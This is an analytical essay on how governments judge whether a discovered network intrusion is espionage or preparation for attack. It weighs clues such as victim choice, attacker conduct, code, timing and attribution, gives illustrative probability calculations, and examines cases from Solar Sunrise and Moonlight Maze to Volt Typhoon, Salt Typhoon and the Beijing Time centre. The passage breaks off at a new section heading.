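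An attack is much harder when it must produce a specific effect. An air force that wants to disable a radar station during a raid, and not a week earlier, needs to know exactly how the station works and what its operators will do when it fails. Assante and Lee rank simple disruption of a control system as significantly easier than making the machinery behave in a designed way, or than attacking and keeping the ability to attack again, though even simple disruption needs some testing.

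Even crude attacks can be serious, and the larger ones also take preparation. Iranian hackers spent months inside the networks of the oil company Saudi Aramco and the Sands casino company before attacking them, and North Korean hackers did much the same at Sony. Attacks that need no access to the target's network tend to be weak. In 2012 Iranian hackers disrupted American banks from outside the banks' networks, and Buchanan and Cunningham judge that this "did not pack much punch".

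Access gained for spying can also be used for attack, but the damage it allows varies. Almost any intruder with enough control over a computer to copy its files could also damage them. Far fewer could shut down a whole organisation, and very few could make a particular machine fail on a particular day. A government that finds a spy in an office network has good reason to fear for its files, but would be wrong to assume that the spy can also cut off the electricity. The gap between spying and attack is narrower in a control system, because most of what an attacker needs to do there is learn how the plant works.

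### Whether access keeps its value

This argument assumes that intruders can keep their access until they need it. Buchanan's book says they can stay in a network indefinitely and choose when to act, but in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues, Slayton objects that this is often untrue. Access is hard to get and keep in systems that aren't connected to the internet, and the longer intruders wait, the more likely someone is to find them. The target can also ruin the effort at any time by changing its computers, perhaps without ever knowing that anyone was there.

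Because access decays, any one intrusion is less of a threat. A plan to attack a power grid may be worthless after the company replaces its control software. But the target isn't much safer if the rival breaks in again, and a state that wants to keep the option of attacking has to do so repeatedly. Slayton also concludes, more worryingly, that cyber operations can gain momentum. An intruder who expects to lose access soon has a reason to use it now. In peacetime there may be nothing to use it for, but in a crisis this pressure could push a government towards attacking early.

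Slayton argues more broadly that attackers have no general advantage in cyberspace. The balance depends on how the kind of attack matches the kind of defence, which two adversaries are involved, and how well they manage their systems. Old computers and industrial control systems are hard to update, which helps attackers, but an isolated network in a hostile country is hard for them to enter and hold. Slayton's study of Stuxnet found that even this attack probably favoured the defence. Assante and Lee likewise consider control networks easier to defend than office networks, if they are well designed and kept off the internet.

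Buchanan agrees that the balance between attackers and defenders varies from one pair of adversaries to another, but he bases his argument on what policymakers believe about it. He finds the belief that attackers have the advantage in Chinese military writing as well as among American officials. Xi Jinping's remarks in a 2016 speech are consistent with this belief. Xi warned that a weakness in a network can stay hidden for years, so that nobody knows who came in or "whether it was an enemy or a friend", and suggested that a dormant intruder could become active at any time.

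Slayton doesn't deny that the belief that attackers have the upper hand creates the dilemma, but thinks scholars should ask where that belief comes from. Defence officials who express it are often also asking for money and authority to conduct their own attacks, and security companies profit from the same fear. Officials may sincerely hold the belief and still be mistaken.

Slayton shows that the danger of an intrusion depends on the network and the intruder, and that officials who reason from a general rule about attackers will often misjudge it. Even when officials are wrong about the danger, Buchanan shows, they can still frighten each other. If Slayton is right about the facts, some of this fear is avoidable, since better-informed officials would worry less about the average intrusion. They would still face the problem that access gained for spying can be repurposed for attack. That problem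 doesn't depend on who has the advantage overall, because by the time a government finds an intruder in an important network, its defences there have already failed at least once.

Lindsay offers a different reason for calm: a spy may not want to attack, because a failed attack exposes the intruder's methods and ends any spying that relied on them. Lindsay argues that networks are so good for collecting intelligence that the difficulty of telling spies from saboteurs may be less dangerous than Buchanan suggests. Assante and Lee agree that espionage is often worth more to an intruder than destruction. But they add that the intruder's goals can change while the access remains, and they advise companies to find and remove spies even when there is no immediate danger.

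## Judging what a discovered intrusion is for

Technicians usually discover an intruder in a network well before they learn why the intruder is there. Their government then has to judge whether the intrusion is espionage or preparation for attack. If officials mistake attack preparation for espionage, they may leave an attacker in place. Klimburg warns in *Shades of Cyber Grey* that officials can also mistake intelligence collection for something more serious.

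Outside computer networks, it is rarely hard to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Brown (2015), in *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, points out that spies carry light weapons, if any, and work alone or in small groups, while soldiers about to fight come in larger numbers with heavier weapons. In a network, spies and attackers both want to get into as many systems as they can, so even an intrusion into thousands of computers could be for spying or for attack.

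The purpose of an intrusion also matters legally. International law leaves espionage largely unregulated and states mostly tolerate it, but the UN Charter forbids the use of force. Entering a network does not by itself count as force. In 2015, Brown thought the United States had said little about whether it would treat an unexplained presence in a network as spying or as something closer to massing troops on a border.

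Analysts have to infer an intrusion's purpose from clues, and a clue helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Stolen passwords, for instance, are almost no help, because a spy and a saboteur both need them. More useful clues are which network the intruder entered, what the intruder did there, what the code can do, when it arrived and who sent it.

### Which network the intruder entered

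Analysts usually know first whose network was breached, which can suggest the intruder's purpose. A foreign ministry's network holds letters and negotiating positions that rivals would like to read, so an intrusion there looks like espionage. A water utility has few secrets, but a town depends on it, so an intrusion there looks more like preparation for an attack. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham say that intruders are more likely to enter industrial control systems to prepare an attack than to gather intelligence, although there are exceptions.

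The breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015, is a fairly clear case of espionage. The intruders took records of people with security clearances, which are valuable to a foreign intelligence service but of little use for shutting down systems. Lester Godefrey, a British government analyst, recounts in *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage* that many American politicians still called it a cyber attack. American intelligence officials called it espionage, and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

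Many networks, however, are useful targets for both spying and sabotage. Godefrey gives the example of a weapons manufacturer, where an intruder may want to steal designs, interfere with the weapons or secure access for a later attack. Even a power or water company has data that someone might want. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory that agencies from seven countries issued in October, describes hackers stealing emails and passwords from organisations around the world. The targets included American critical infrastructure (services such as power, water and transport).

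Analysts who see only one victim can also misjudge the purpose of a whole campaign. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a three-year operation against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks. An analyst at a government department might reasonably have suspected spying, while an analyst at a utility might have suspected preparation for attack.

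An intruder's code sometimes ends up in a network the intruder did not choose. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) considers how hacking could set off a nuclear crisis by mistake. Code meant for an ordinary military network could accidentally spread into one that supports nuclear forces, and the target might well conclude that someone had put it there deliberately.

### What the intruder did there

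An intruder who has copied thousands of emails, sent them abroad and shown no interest in the machinery looks like a spy. One who takes almost nothing but studies which computer controls which pump looks more like someone preparing an attack. Small trial attacks and increased communication between the intruder and the code left in the network are also signs of preparation, according to Buchanan and Cunningham.

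Neither increased communication by the intruder nor a trial attack is a reliable sign that an attack is coming. Communication also increases during routine intelligence collection, and an attack can come without any increase. A trial attack would be better evidence, since a spy has little reason to carry one out, but attackers usually test on their own equipment, where the target can't see the test.

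Analysts may also mistake ordinary damage for a trial attack. Brown explains that spying itself often harms a system, because the intruder may weaken the antivirus software or the encryption, or force a computer to restart. Acton expects that officials who fear hacking will also sometimes blame a cyber attack for a failure caused by bad design or ageing parts. The people who run the system may be especially tempted to do so if they would otherwise be held responsible.

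The record of what an intruder did is often incomplete. Some intruders use the tools already on a system instead of bringing their own, a method known as living off the land. According to *US and International Partners Publish Cybersecurity Advisory* (2024), a notice from the TSA, the US transport security agency, Chinese hackers use this method to blend in with normal activity and limit what ordinary logs capture. If the logs show no stolen files, the intruder may have taken none, which would suggest preparation for an attack, or may have taken many without the logs recording it.

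Even a full record of an intruder's activity shows only what the intruder has done so far. Buchanan and Cunningham say that if the intruder later repurposed the access, the target might see no sign of the change. A year of reading emails is therefore good evidence of what the intruder wanted that year, but weaker evidence of how the intruder will use the access later.

### What the code can do

If the intruder left code behind, analysts can examine what it does. A program that can only copy information and send it out suggests espionage. One that can send harmful commands to a particular model of industrial equipment strongly suggests preparation for attack, because it is hard to see why a spy would want it.

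A lot of code could be used for either spying or attack. Brown's example is a program that lets its user log on with an administrator's privileges and then copy or destroy files. The program would suit an intruder who only meant to read files, but Brown thinks a target could see this kind of lasting access as the equivalent of planted explosives.

Harmless code is weaker evidence of an intruder's intent than harmful code, because attackers can deliver the destructive part at the last moment or, as in the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, use the victim's own controls instead.

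Acton adds that the network would not be safe even if analysts quickly and confidently established that a program could be used only for spying. The program came in through a weakness in the network's defences, and until the defenders find and fix it, the intruder could use it to send in something destructive. Knowing what the first program can do is therefore not enough to judge what the intruder can do.

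The analysis also takes time. In a crisis, Acton warns, officials may have to make their decisions before the analysts have finished.

### When it arrived

Buchanan and Cunningham suggest that an intrusion during or just before a crisis may be intended to influence it. But they add that a state that starts preparing a sophisticated attack once the crisis has begun has almost certainly left it too late, while it still badly needs to know what its rival is about to do. A new intrusion in the middle of a crisis therefore fits espionage at least as well as preparation for an attack, unless the intruder plans something crude, such as wiping files. An intrusion that began quietly three years earlier could also serve either purpose.

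Analysts can easily confuse the date an intruder arrived with the date it was discovered. Defenders search harder in a crisis and may find intruders who have been there for years. A minister who first hears of the intrusion then may mistake it for the rival's latest move.

How easy an intrusion is to find is a related clue. Buchanan and Cunningham say an easily found intrusion may be one that the intruder meant to use at once, without taking the time to hide it properly, which would make good concealment mildly reassuring. But Chinese military writers thought in 2015 that preparing an attack takes far more concealment than spying does, which would make good concealment a bad sign. The two views are compatible if the first applies to attacks planned for the near future and the second to attacks planned for a distant war. An analyst would therefore need to know which kind of attack to expect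 before using this clue, and an intrusion may also be easy to find because a spy was careless.

### Who sent it

If analysts can identify the group responsible, they can look at its record. A group that has stolen documents for ten years without breaking anything is probably stealing documents again, whereas one that has caused a blackout deserves more suspicion. They can also consider whether the group belongs to an intelligence service or to a military unit that trains for attack.

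But the same people often do both the spying and the attacking. General Paul Nakasone led the NSA at the same time as US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in networks. The Dutch team that watched Cozy Bear also had permission to attack hostile networks. A target that traced an intrusion to one of these organisations would still not know what the intruder intended.

In a review of Buchanan's book, Nina Kollars, a scholar of military technology, argues that the security dilemma is a theory about states, but skilled hackers move in and out of government work. Their motives range from patriotism to money to fun. Even if analysts can name the hackers, they may not know whether a state ordered the intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. Kollars's example is WannaCry, an attack in which hackers locked hospitals' computers and demanded payment. Investigators linked it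 to the Lazarus Group, hackers with ties to North Korea, but it was unclear how far the North Korean government had directed what looked like a criminal scheme to make money. In an introduction to the same set of reviews, Joseph Nye mentions Chinese hackers who worked for the army during the day and for themselves in the evening.

It is often unclear whether a government supports the "patriotic hackers" who act in its country's name, according to *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*. Private companies make a government's role even harder to judge. The hackers in the FBI advisory had links to the Chinese government, but a company called Integrity Technology Group enabled their work.

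Kollars thought this uncertainty might reduce tensions, because a government that can't be sure a rival state is to blame has a reason not to retaliate. The same uncertainty could also help an aggressive state pass off its own attack as ordinary crime.

Buchanan welcomed research on such hackers but was more sceptical about their power. States can do things that no individual can, such as making secret arrangements with telecommunications companies. In 2015 China used the system that censors its internet to attack the website GitHub, and only a state could have built that system. When an intrusion needed resources on this scale, analysts can be fairly sure that a state was behind it. Kollars's objection is strongest for intrusions that need fewer resources, which a spy agency, a contractor or a gifted student could have carried out.

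A country with several enemies may also struggle to tell which of them is behind an intrusion. Acton points out that China, Russia and North Korea all have reasons to enter American nuclear networks. If American officials found an intruder during a confrontation with one of these countries, they might feel they had to assume that country was responsible. They made a similar assumption about Iraq in 1998, when the intruders in their military networks were teenagers. Attribution usually becomes more accurate with time, but officials may not have much time in a crisis.

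Knowing who is behind an intrusion can also bias an analyst's reading of the other evidence. Schneier (2014) recalled in *Computer Network Exploitation vs. Computer Network Attack* that Americans called Chinese intrusions "cyberattacks" and sometimes spoke of war, but when Snowden revealed that the NSA was doing the same thing, they called it espionage and said that everyone does it. A group's past conduct is evidence of its purpose, but its nationality alone is weak evidence of whether it is spying or preparing an attack.

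### How agencies have inferred intent

*Espionage or War Preparation* (Burton, November 2026) examines how investigators in the United States and allied countries judged intrusions by foreign governments from February 2024 to October 2026. Burton analysed documents using two established methods. The Diamond Model describes an intrusion in terms of the adversary, its tools, the infrastructure that carried the operation and the victim. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method from the CIA, requires the analyst to test each piece of evidence against every explanation, disregard evidence that fits all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

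Burton found that the same access served different purposes, and that the choice of victims was the strongest evidence of intent. American agencies relied on Volt Typhoon's choice of victims when they judged in February 2024 that the group was preparing to cause disruption. They said in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* that neither the group's targets nor its behaviour fitted traditional espionage.

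Analysts should be able to learn more about an intrusion's purpose from its victims than from its code or timing. Intruders can disguise their tools and wait as long as they like, but anyone who wants to stop a town's water by hacking has to get into the systems that supply it. Knowing that the victim was critical infrastructure isn't enough, though, because analysts have to ask what a rival could do with the particular network. Burton also discusses a warning that 23 agencies from 13 countries issued in August 2025 about intrusions into telecommunications networks. These are critical infrastructure too, but the agencies were concerned that Chinese intelligence services could use them to track people around the world.

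Burton also found that investigating agencies needed independent evidence before they could rely on a declared motive, and that the accused governments publicly disputed the agencies' findings. China, for instance, called Volt Typhoon an international ransomware gang. Countries that made a judgement together depended on sharing what they knew.

Burton also concluded that stating a level of confidence guarded against bias. Microsoft, for example, had only medium confidence in its 2023 judgement of Volt Typhoon's intentions (Bamber and Shelley 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*). The practice is sensible, but its effect on bias is hard to establish from documents, which record how the agencies worded their conclusions but not how their analysts reached them.

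The main finding needs similar caution. Burton worked alone, from public documents, and mostly on Chinese cases. Agencies publish what they can without exposing their sources, and they can publish a list of victims much more easily than an intercepted order. Victim selection may therefore have mattered less in the agencies' private deliberations than in their public explanations. Hackers from countries other than China may also choose their victims differently. The study can show how the agencies reasoned, but checking whether they were right would take independent knowledge of what the intruders wanted.

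### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival has carried out 100 intrusions, 20 to prepare for attack and 80 for espionage. If technicians find one of them and know nothing else about it, the chance that it is preparation for attack is 0.20. Statisticians call this starting figure the prior.

Now suppose the technicians found it in a water utility, and that intruders preparing an attack are 8 times as likely as spies to enter one. For instance, 40% of the preparatory intrusions might be in water utilities, but only 5% of the espionage intrusions. Water utilities would then have 8 preparatory intrusions and 4 espionage intrusions, so the chance that this one is preparatory rises to 8 in 12, or 0.67.

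If they found it in a foreign ministry instead, preparation for an attack would become less likely. Suppose an intruder preparing an attack has a 10% chance of entering a ministry, compared with 40% for a spy. That gives 2 preparatory intrusions and 32 cases of espionage, so the chance of preparation falls to 2 in 34, or about 0.06.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds of preparation are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67. Multiplying 0.25 by a quarter instead gives odds of 1 to 16, a probability of 0.06.

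These results depend heavily on the prior, about which experts disagree. The chance that the intrusion at the water utility is preparation for attack would be only 0.30 with a prior of 0.05, but 0.89 with a prior of 0.50, so two analysts who agree about every clue could still give their minister opposite advice. The 2024 TSA notice described a recent shift in Chinese activity from a focus on espionage to preparing for possible attacks on American infrastructure, which would justify a higher prior. *Unpacking state-sponsored cyber conflict* (William Akoto, American University, 2026) reports that scholars are divided over whether covert cyber operations are mainly a contest between intelligence services or a tool of strategic competition. Akoto sees them as an intelligence contest in which states organise some campaigns to cause strategic harm that adds up over time.

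An analyst can multiply the odds again for each further clue, but only if that clue adds new information. Anyone who breaks into a water utility, whatever their purpose, is likely to come across plans of the pumps. An analyst who has already counted the choice of victim should therefore not treat copied pump plans as a completely separate sign of preparation.

So far the calculation covers only what the intruder is doing now. Suppose there is also a 0.30 chance that an intruder who is only spying would use the access for an attack in a crisis. The danger is then the chance that the access is already preparation for an attack or would be used for one in a crisis. Of the 4 spies in water utilities, 1.2 would switch on average, so the danger is 9.2 in 12. Of the 32 spies in foreign ministries, 9.6 would switch on average, so the danger is 11.6 in 34.

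| | Water utility | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of preparation before considering the network | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of this target under preparation, compared with espionage | 8 times | One quarter |
| Chance of preparation after considering the network | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Danger, including a 0.30 chance that a spy switches to attack | 0.77 | 0.34 |

On present purpose alone, the intrusion at the utility is about eleven times as likely to be preparation as the one at the ministry, but it is little more than twice as dangerous once the calculation includes repurposing. At the ministry, more than four-fifths of the danger comes from intruders who are only spying when the technicians find them. Better evidence about what those intruders are doing would not remove that part of the danger. Even if the analysts were certain that an intruder was only spying, the danger would still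 be 0.30.

The example simplifies by counting all preparation as dangerous, although some states prepare options they never use. It also gives every spy the same chance of switching to attack, though wiping a ministry's files takes far less preparation than stopping a utility's pumps, and it treats those two outcomes as equally bad.

More realistic numbers would change the results, but defenders still could not determine from evidence of an intruder's present purpose how the intruder will use the access in future. That use depends on whether the two countries end up in a crisis, how much work an attack would still take and whether the intruder can still get in. Defenders have the most control over access. If they find and close the vulnerability that Acton worries about, they reduce the danger whatever the intruder intended.

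## How officials read three real intrusions

American officials have had to make this judgement many times. In three cases, the public record is detailed enough to compare what they first thought with what investigators later learned.

### Solar Sunrise

For most of February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified computers at the US Defense Department, in a case investigators called Solar Sunrise. In declassified memos collected by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, the FBI counted at least 11 compromised systems and listed intrusions or attempts at air force bases across the United States, a naval station at Pearl Harbor and a Marine base on Okinawa.

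The computers held no classified records, but they handled logistics, administration and accounting. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told the Senate that this was the core data the military needed to manage its forces and send them abroad. General John Campbell, who ran information operations for the Joint Staff, feared that an intruder who disabled one part of the system could delay a deployment, as Buchanan and Cunningham recount in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*.

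The United States was deploying about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf and threatening air strikes after Iraq had closed three sites to United Nations weapons inspectors. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Clinton soon after the search for the intruders began that a real cyber war could be starting and that Iraq might be behind it.

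Officials had three reasons to suspect Iraq. The intrusions coincided with the build-up, they hit systems that the build-up depended on, and some of the traffic passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. Less than a year earlier, the government had also rehearsed a break-in to military networks by foreign hackers, and that exercise may have made an Iraqi operation easier to imagine.

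The Emirati connection deserved some weight, since an Iraqi intruder would probably have had to use it. But intruders often route their traffic through other people's computers, and this trail also ran through Harvard and through universities and colleges in Utah and Texas. The timing was weaker evidence. People broke into military computers whether or not there was a crisis in the Gulf, and the crisis mainly changed how much officials worried about these break-ins.

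Hamre later said that after about a week officials were convinced they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers, but added that "we didn't know for sure" because part of the trail led overseas (DVIDS's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Meanwhile, the military told its staff to install security patches, the FBI collected logs from Harvard and other places the intruders had passed through, and several parts of the government prepared for a possible response.

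In late February investigators traced the intrusions to two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an older hacker in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum. The National Security Archive describes Tenenbaum as a teenager too, while Buchanan and Cunningham count three teenagers and a 20-year-old mentor. By either account, the hackers had nothing to do with Iraq and broke in for fun and bragging rights. Hamre had called the intrusions the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen, so looking organised was poor evidence that a state was responsible.

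Officials were wrong about who the intruders were and what they wanted, but they had reason to worry about what the intruders could do. The teenagers had gained full control of some of the computers, and Iraqi agents with the same access could have tried to slow the deployment. Officials took about three weeks to rule out Iraqi involvement, and in a faster crisis they might have had to decide on military action before they knew who was responsible.

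### Moonlight Maze

On 7 October 1996, someone broke into a computer nicknamed "Baby Doe" at the Colorado School of Mines and went from there to NASA, the Navy, the Air Force and many other American networks. *Russia and Cyber Operations* (Buchanan and Sulmeyer, 2016) dates the start of Moonlight Maze to this break-in. The FBI opened its investigation in July 1998. By then the intruders had also reached nuclear weapons laboratories and computers in Britain, Canada, Germany and Brazil.

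The intruders took mostly unclassified but sensitive material about defence research. Investigators estimated that a printed copy would stack as tall as the Washington Monument, and others later estimated three times that height. The government has never published a full account.

Buchanan and Cunningham recount that some senior officials described the campaign as close to war. Richard Clarke, a national security official at the White House, called it "cyberwar reconnaissance". Hamre went further and told members of Congress at a secret briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

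The best evidence was about who the intruders were. The intrusions were traced to Russian internet addresses, and the journalist Rachel Chalmers reported in 1999 that they appeared to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and took place only during business hours in Moscow. This suggested that the intruders had office jobs, probably in the Russian government, but it didn't show whether their job was to steal documents or to prepare an attack.

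The evidence about the intruders' purpose was mixed. They copied lists of files and looked through people's directories without shutting anything down, which suggests espionage, but they also installed tools that would let them return. In November 1999 an NSA official said the Americans were still unsure whether the intruders had left hidden ways back in, according to Reuters' *Moscow Said To Withhold Full Help On Cyber-Blitz* (1999). Officials therefore could not rule out a later attack, though nothing they made public showed that anyone was planning one.

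The American response is a small example of the cybersecurity dilemma. Investigators at first only watched, because breaking into the intruders' computers might have counted as an act of war if a state was behind them. *Many Hands in the Cookie Jar*, a study by Hodgson, Shokh and Balk (2022) for the research organisation RAND, describes how they then set up a decoy website. When the intruders copied files from it, they also took a hidden beacon that the Americans could track. Buchanan and Cunningham, drawing on a history by Thomas Rid, add that the United States eventually broke into Russian computers to learn more. The two accounts are compatible if the early caution wore off. Any Russian technician who found the Americans there would have faced the same question Hamre had faced in Washington.

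The FBI also sent a team to Moscow in April 1999. Russian investigators were surprisingly helpful at first, and even acknowledged, probably without permission, that government operators were likely responsible. Then Russia's intelligence service denied any involvement and the cooperation stopped. The intrusions paused after the visit, but within a few months American defenders found new ones that were harder to analyse. The State Department later made a formal diplomatic protest.

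The United States did not retaliate. One former senior official told Hodgson and colleagues that the Americans were spying in the same way, "more of it and more effectively", and didn't want to draw attention to it. Hamre spoke of war, but the government responded much as it would have to espionage.

That reading has held up better than Hamre's. No disruptive attack followed, and Buchanan and Sulmeyer treat the campaign as intelligence collection, separately from Russian operations that put targets at risk of attack. The same people may also have gone on spying. Securelist's *Penquin's Moonlit Maze* describes research into whether they became Turla, a Russian group still active decades later. The old and new tools share some code, but SecurityWeek reported that the researchers needed more evidence to be certain.

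### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft revealed that a Chinese state hacking group, which it called Volt Typhoon, had been entering critical infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. The victims included communications, utility, transport and maritime organisations. The intruders stole passwords, explored the networks and used almost no malicious code. They sent their traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers to make it look ordinary.

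Microsoft knew the group mainly for espionage, and said in its announcement that the group's behaviour suggested it intended to spy and stay hidden for as long as possible. But Microsoft also judged, with "moderate confidence", that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. It published little of its reasoning for this second judgement. Guam was probably a factor, because the island has large American air and naval bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan.

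Some of this caution disappeared in the news coverage. *China-backed hacker group called 'Volt Typhoon'*, an Associated Press report (Bajak, 2023), said the hackers "could be laying the technical groundwork" for disruption, but the headline in Fortune said they had "been working to cripple American infrastructure".

By February 2024 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) were highly confident that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. Their joint advisory contained evidence that Microsoft had not published. The intruders had kept access to some victims for at least five years, so they must have started well before mid-2021. They had copied diagrams and documents about control systems and electrical switching equipment. At one water utility they spent nine months moving through the network and reached a server that may have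 given them a way into treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

This was much better evidence of purpose than officials had in the two older cases. A diagram of a substation is of some use to a spy, but far more useful to someone who wants to switch the substation off. The advisory still did not prove that the group intended to use its access. The group relied on tools already present in its victims' networks, so investigators had no destructive program to cite as evidence.

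Around the start of 2024, the FBI used court orders to remove the group's code from the hijacked routers. China denied responsibility. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center attributed the intrusions to a ransomware gang, then accused American agencies of inventing the threat to get money from Congress.

Chinese officials may have been more candid in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, they had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remark was indirect, but most of the American delegation took it as an admission and a warning. If the report is accurate, the remark is the closest thing to a statement of intent by the intruding government. It is still hard to interpret, because a government that wants to deter a rival benefits if the rival believes its own power and water are at risk, even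 if the intruders were originally sent to spy.

The group had meanwhile found another way to hide. In October, the American telecommunications company Lumen published *Silent Train* (2026), which describes a system in which the group hijacks a few devices, links them into a chain, works through the chain and then cleans up after itself. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, told Kapko (2026) in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes and that its sessions lasted about four hours on average. Horka thought the system would be very hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down".

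Lumen first saw steady activity on the network in November 2023, shortly before the FBI acted, although DiMolfetta described it as built after the American crackdown. The group already had this replacement before it lost the routers, and came to rely on it more afterward.

Lumen notified hundreds of victims over three years, most often in Hawaii, California and Texas. DiMolfetta's sources said Energy Department facilities were affected too. The group repeatedly targeted systems that administrators use to manage many other computers, and exploited at least four zero-days. Lumen concluded from the choice of victims that the group wanted lasting access to networks that support American defence, logistics and communications, especially in a crisis in the Indo-Pacific.

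These findings are strong evidence that the group is persistent and well resourced, but weaker evidence about its purpose. The victims also included defence contractors, telecommunications companies and universities with military links, all of which are attractive to spies. A system that controls thousands of other computers is attractive to spies too, since an intruder can use it to copy data as easily as to shut things down. Lumen was not a fully independent check on the government's judgement, because it had worked with American agencies against the earlier router network. Horka also warned against treating Lumen's observations as a complete count of the group's activity.

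No attack has followed, so the judgement of February 2024 remains untested. Bamber and Shelley call Volt Typhoon a long-running espionage campaign and, in the same sentence, report the assessment that it was preparing to disrupt vital services. The group may be doing both.

### Salt Typhoon

American officials read another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, mainly as espionage. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and obtained the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, from which Chinese intelligence could learn whom the Americans were watching.

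Officials read the two campaigns differently because of what the intruders took. A politician's calls are useful to a spy immediately, whereas documents about switching equipment are mostly useful to someone who may want to operate it. The type of company does not explain the difference, since Volt Typhoon also entered telecommunications networks, and Microsoft's original worry was about communications.

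The espionage reading fits what Salt Typhoon is known to have done, but someone who controls equipment at the centre of a telephone network might be able to interrupt calls as well as collect records of them.

A 2026 congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies had kept equipment, data centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One company's network appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is weak evidence that the company took part, because internet traffic routinely crosses networks whose owners don't know what it contains. It also does little to show whether the hackers wanted to spy or to disrupt.

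### How Chinese officials read American intrusions

Chinese leaders have described the same fear. Xi Jinping gave the 2016 warning about dormant intruders less than three years after Snowden's leaks about American spying on China. Chinese security scholars often cited those leaks as proof of their country's vulnerability, and also claimed that the NSA had targeted Chinese military networks.

Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020 that China had never publicly acknowledged finding a foreign state in its government or military networks, so outsiders could not study how it had reacted. The government now discusses particular cases, and in three accusations from 2025, Chinese authorities drew distinctions much like the Americans'.

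In April, police in the northern city of Harbin named three people who they said worked for the NSA. They accused the three of breaking into systems for the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February, and of targeting energy, transport, water and communications organisations in the surrounding province. Part of the accusation closely matched Xi's warning. The police said the NSA had sent unexplained data to computers running Microsoft Windows, and they suspected the data was meant to activate hidden access planted earlier.

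In August the Cyber Security Association of China accused American intelligence agencies of controlling the email servers of a large military company for almost a year. The association presented the intrusion as theft of military secrets, which is espionage.

The most serious reading came in October, when the Ministry of State Security accused the Americans of breaking into the centre that keeps Beijing Time. It said they had first spied on staff members' phones and then used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers. It also accused them of trying to reach the system that sends out precise time signals, so they could disable it later. The ministry said it had helped the centre cut off the intruders and strengthen its defences.

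Chinese officials reached this conclusion much as American officials did with Volt Typhoon, by considering what the intruder could do with that network. The inference is reasonable because many other systems depend on accurate time. But a spy would also steal passwords and try to move further into the network, and the NSA might have wanted to learn how China's timing technology works, because precise timing has many military uses.

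The American case against Volt Typhoon is easier to check than the Chinese accusations. Microsoft published its findings separately, agencies from allied countries co-signed the advisory, and many of the victims are private companies that can examine their own systems. The Chinese accusations come from one state's authorities, who also use them to answer American accusations. That is a reason to trust the accusations less. It is not a reason to dismiss them, since the United States has prepared attacks on foreign infrastructure before, as with Nitro Zeus in Iran.

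### Which clues decided, and which readings are untested

| Case | Officials' reading | Clue that seems to have mattered most | What is known now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise | Possibly an attack by Iraq | Timing | Young hackers with no state behind them |
| Moonlight Maze | "Cyber war" to some officials | Russian origin | Years of theft and no known attack |
| Volt Typhoon | Preparation for attack | Choice of victims | No known attack; purpose untested |
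| Salt Typhoon | Mainly espionage | What the intruders took | Theft confirmed; future use unknown |
| Beijing Time centre | Preparation for attack | Choice of victim | No known attack; purpose untested |

In the 1990s, officials relied on an intrusion's timing and origin, which reveal little about its purpose. In the later cases, they relied on which targets the intruders chose and what they took. This is better evidence, but it may seem stronger than it is because nobody has yet been able to check the officials' conclusions.

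Solar Sunrise is the only case in which investigators caught the intruders and could establish their motives. In the other two, the main evidence for judging how officials read the intrusion is that no attack has come so far. How much this proves depends on when officials expected an attack.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an official in 2021 thought there was a 67% chance, or odds of 2 to 1, that Volt Typhoon was preparing for attack. Suppose also that a group preparing for a war over Taiwan would attack only if the war came, and that the chance of war was 3% a year. Such a group would have an 86% chance of not attacking for five years. If a group that was only spying would certainly not have attacked, five years without an attack would multiply the odds by 0.86 and lower the chance of preparation only to 63%.

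Now suppose the official had given a group preparing for attack a 30% chance of striking each year, even in peacetime. Such a group would have only a 17% chance of staying quiet for five years, so the same silence would lower the estimated probability of preparation from 0.67 to 0.25.

Five years without damage are therefore almost no evidence against the American reading of Volt Typhoon, or against a Chinese fear that the NSA is preparing for a future war. They are stronger evidence against Hamre's description of Moonlight Maze, because a war that has already begun should cause some damage fairly soon.

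## Choosing a response to a discovered intrusion

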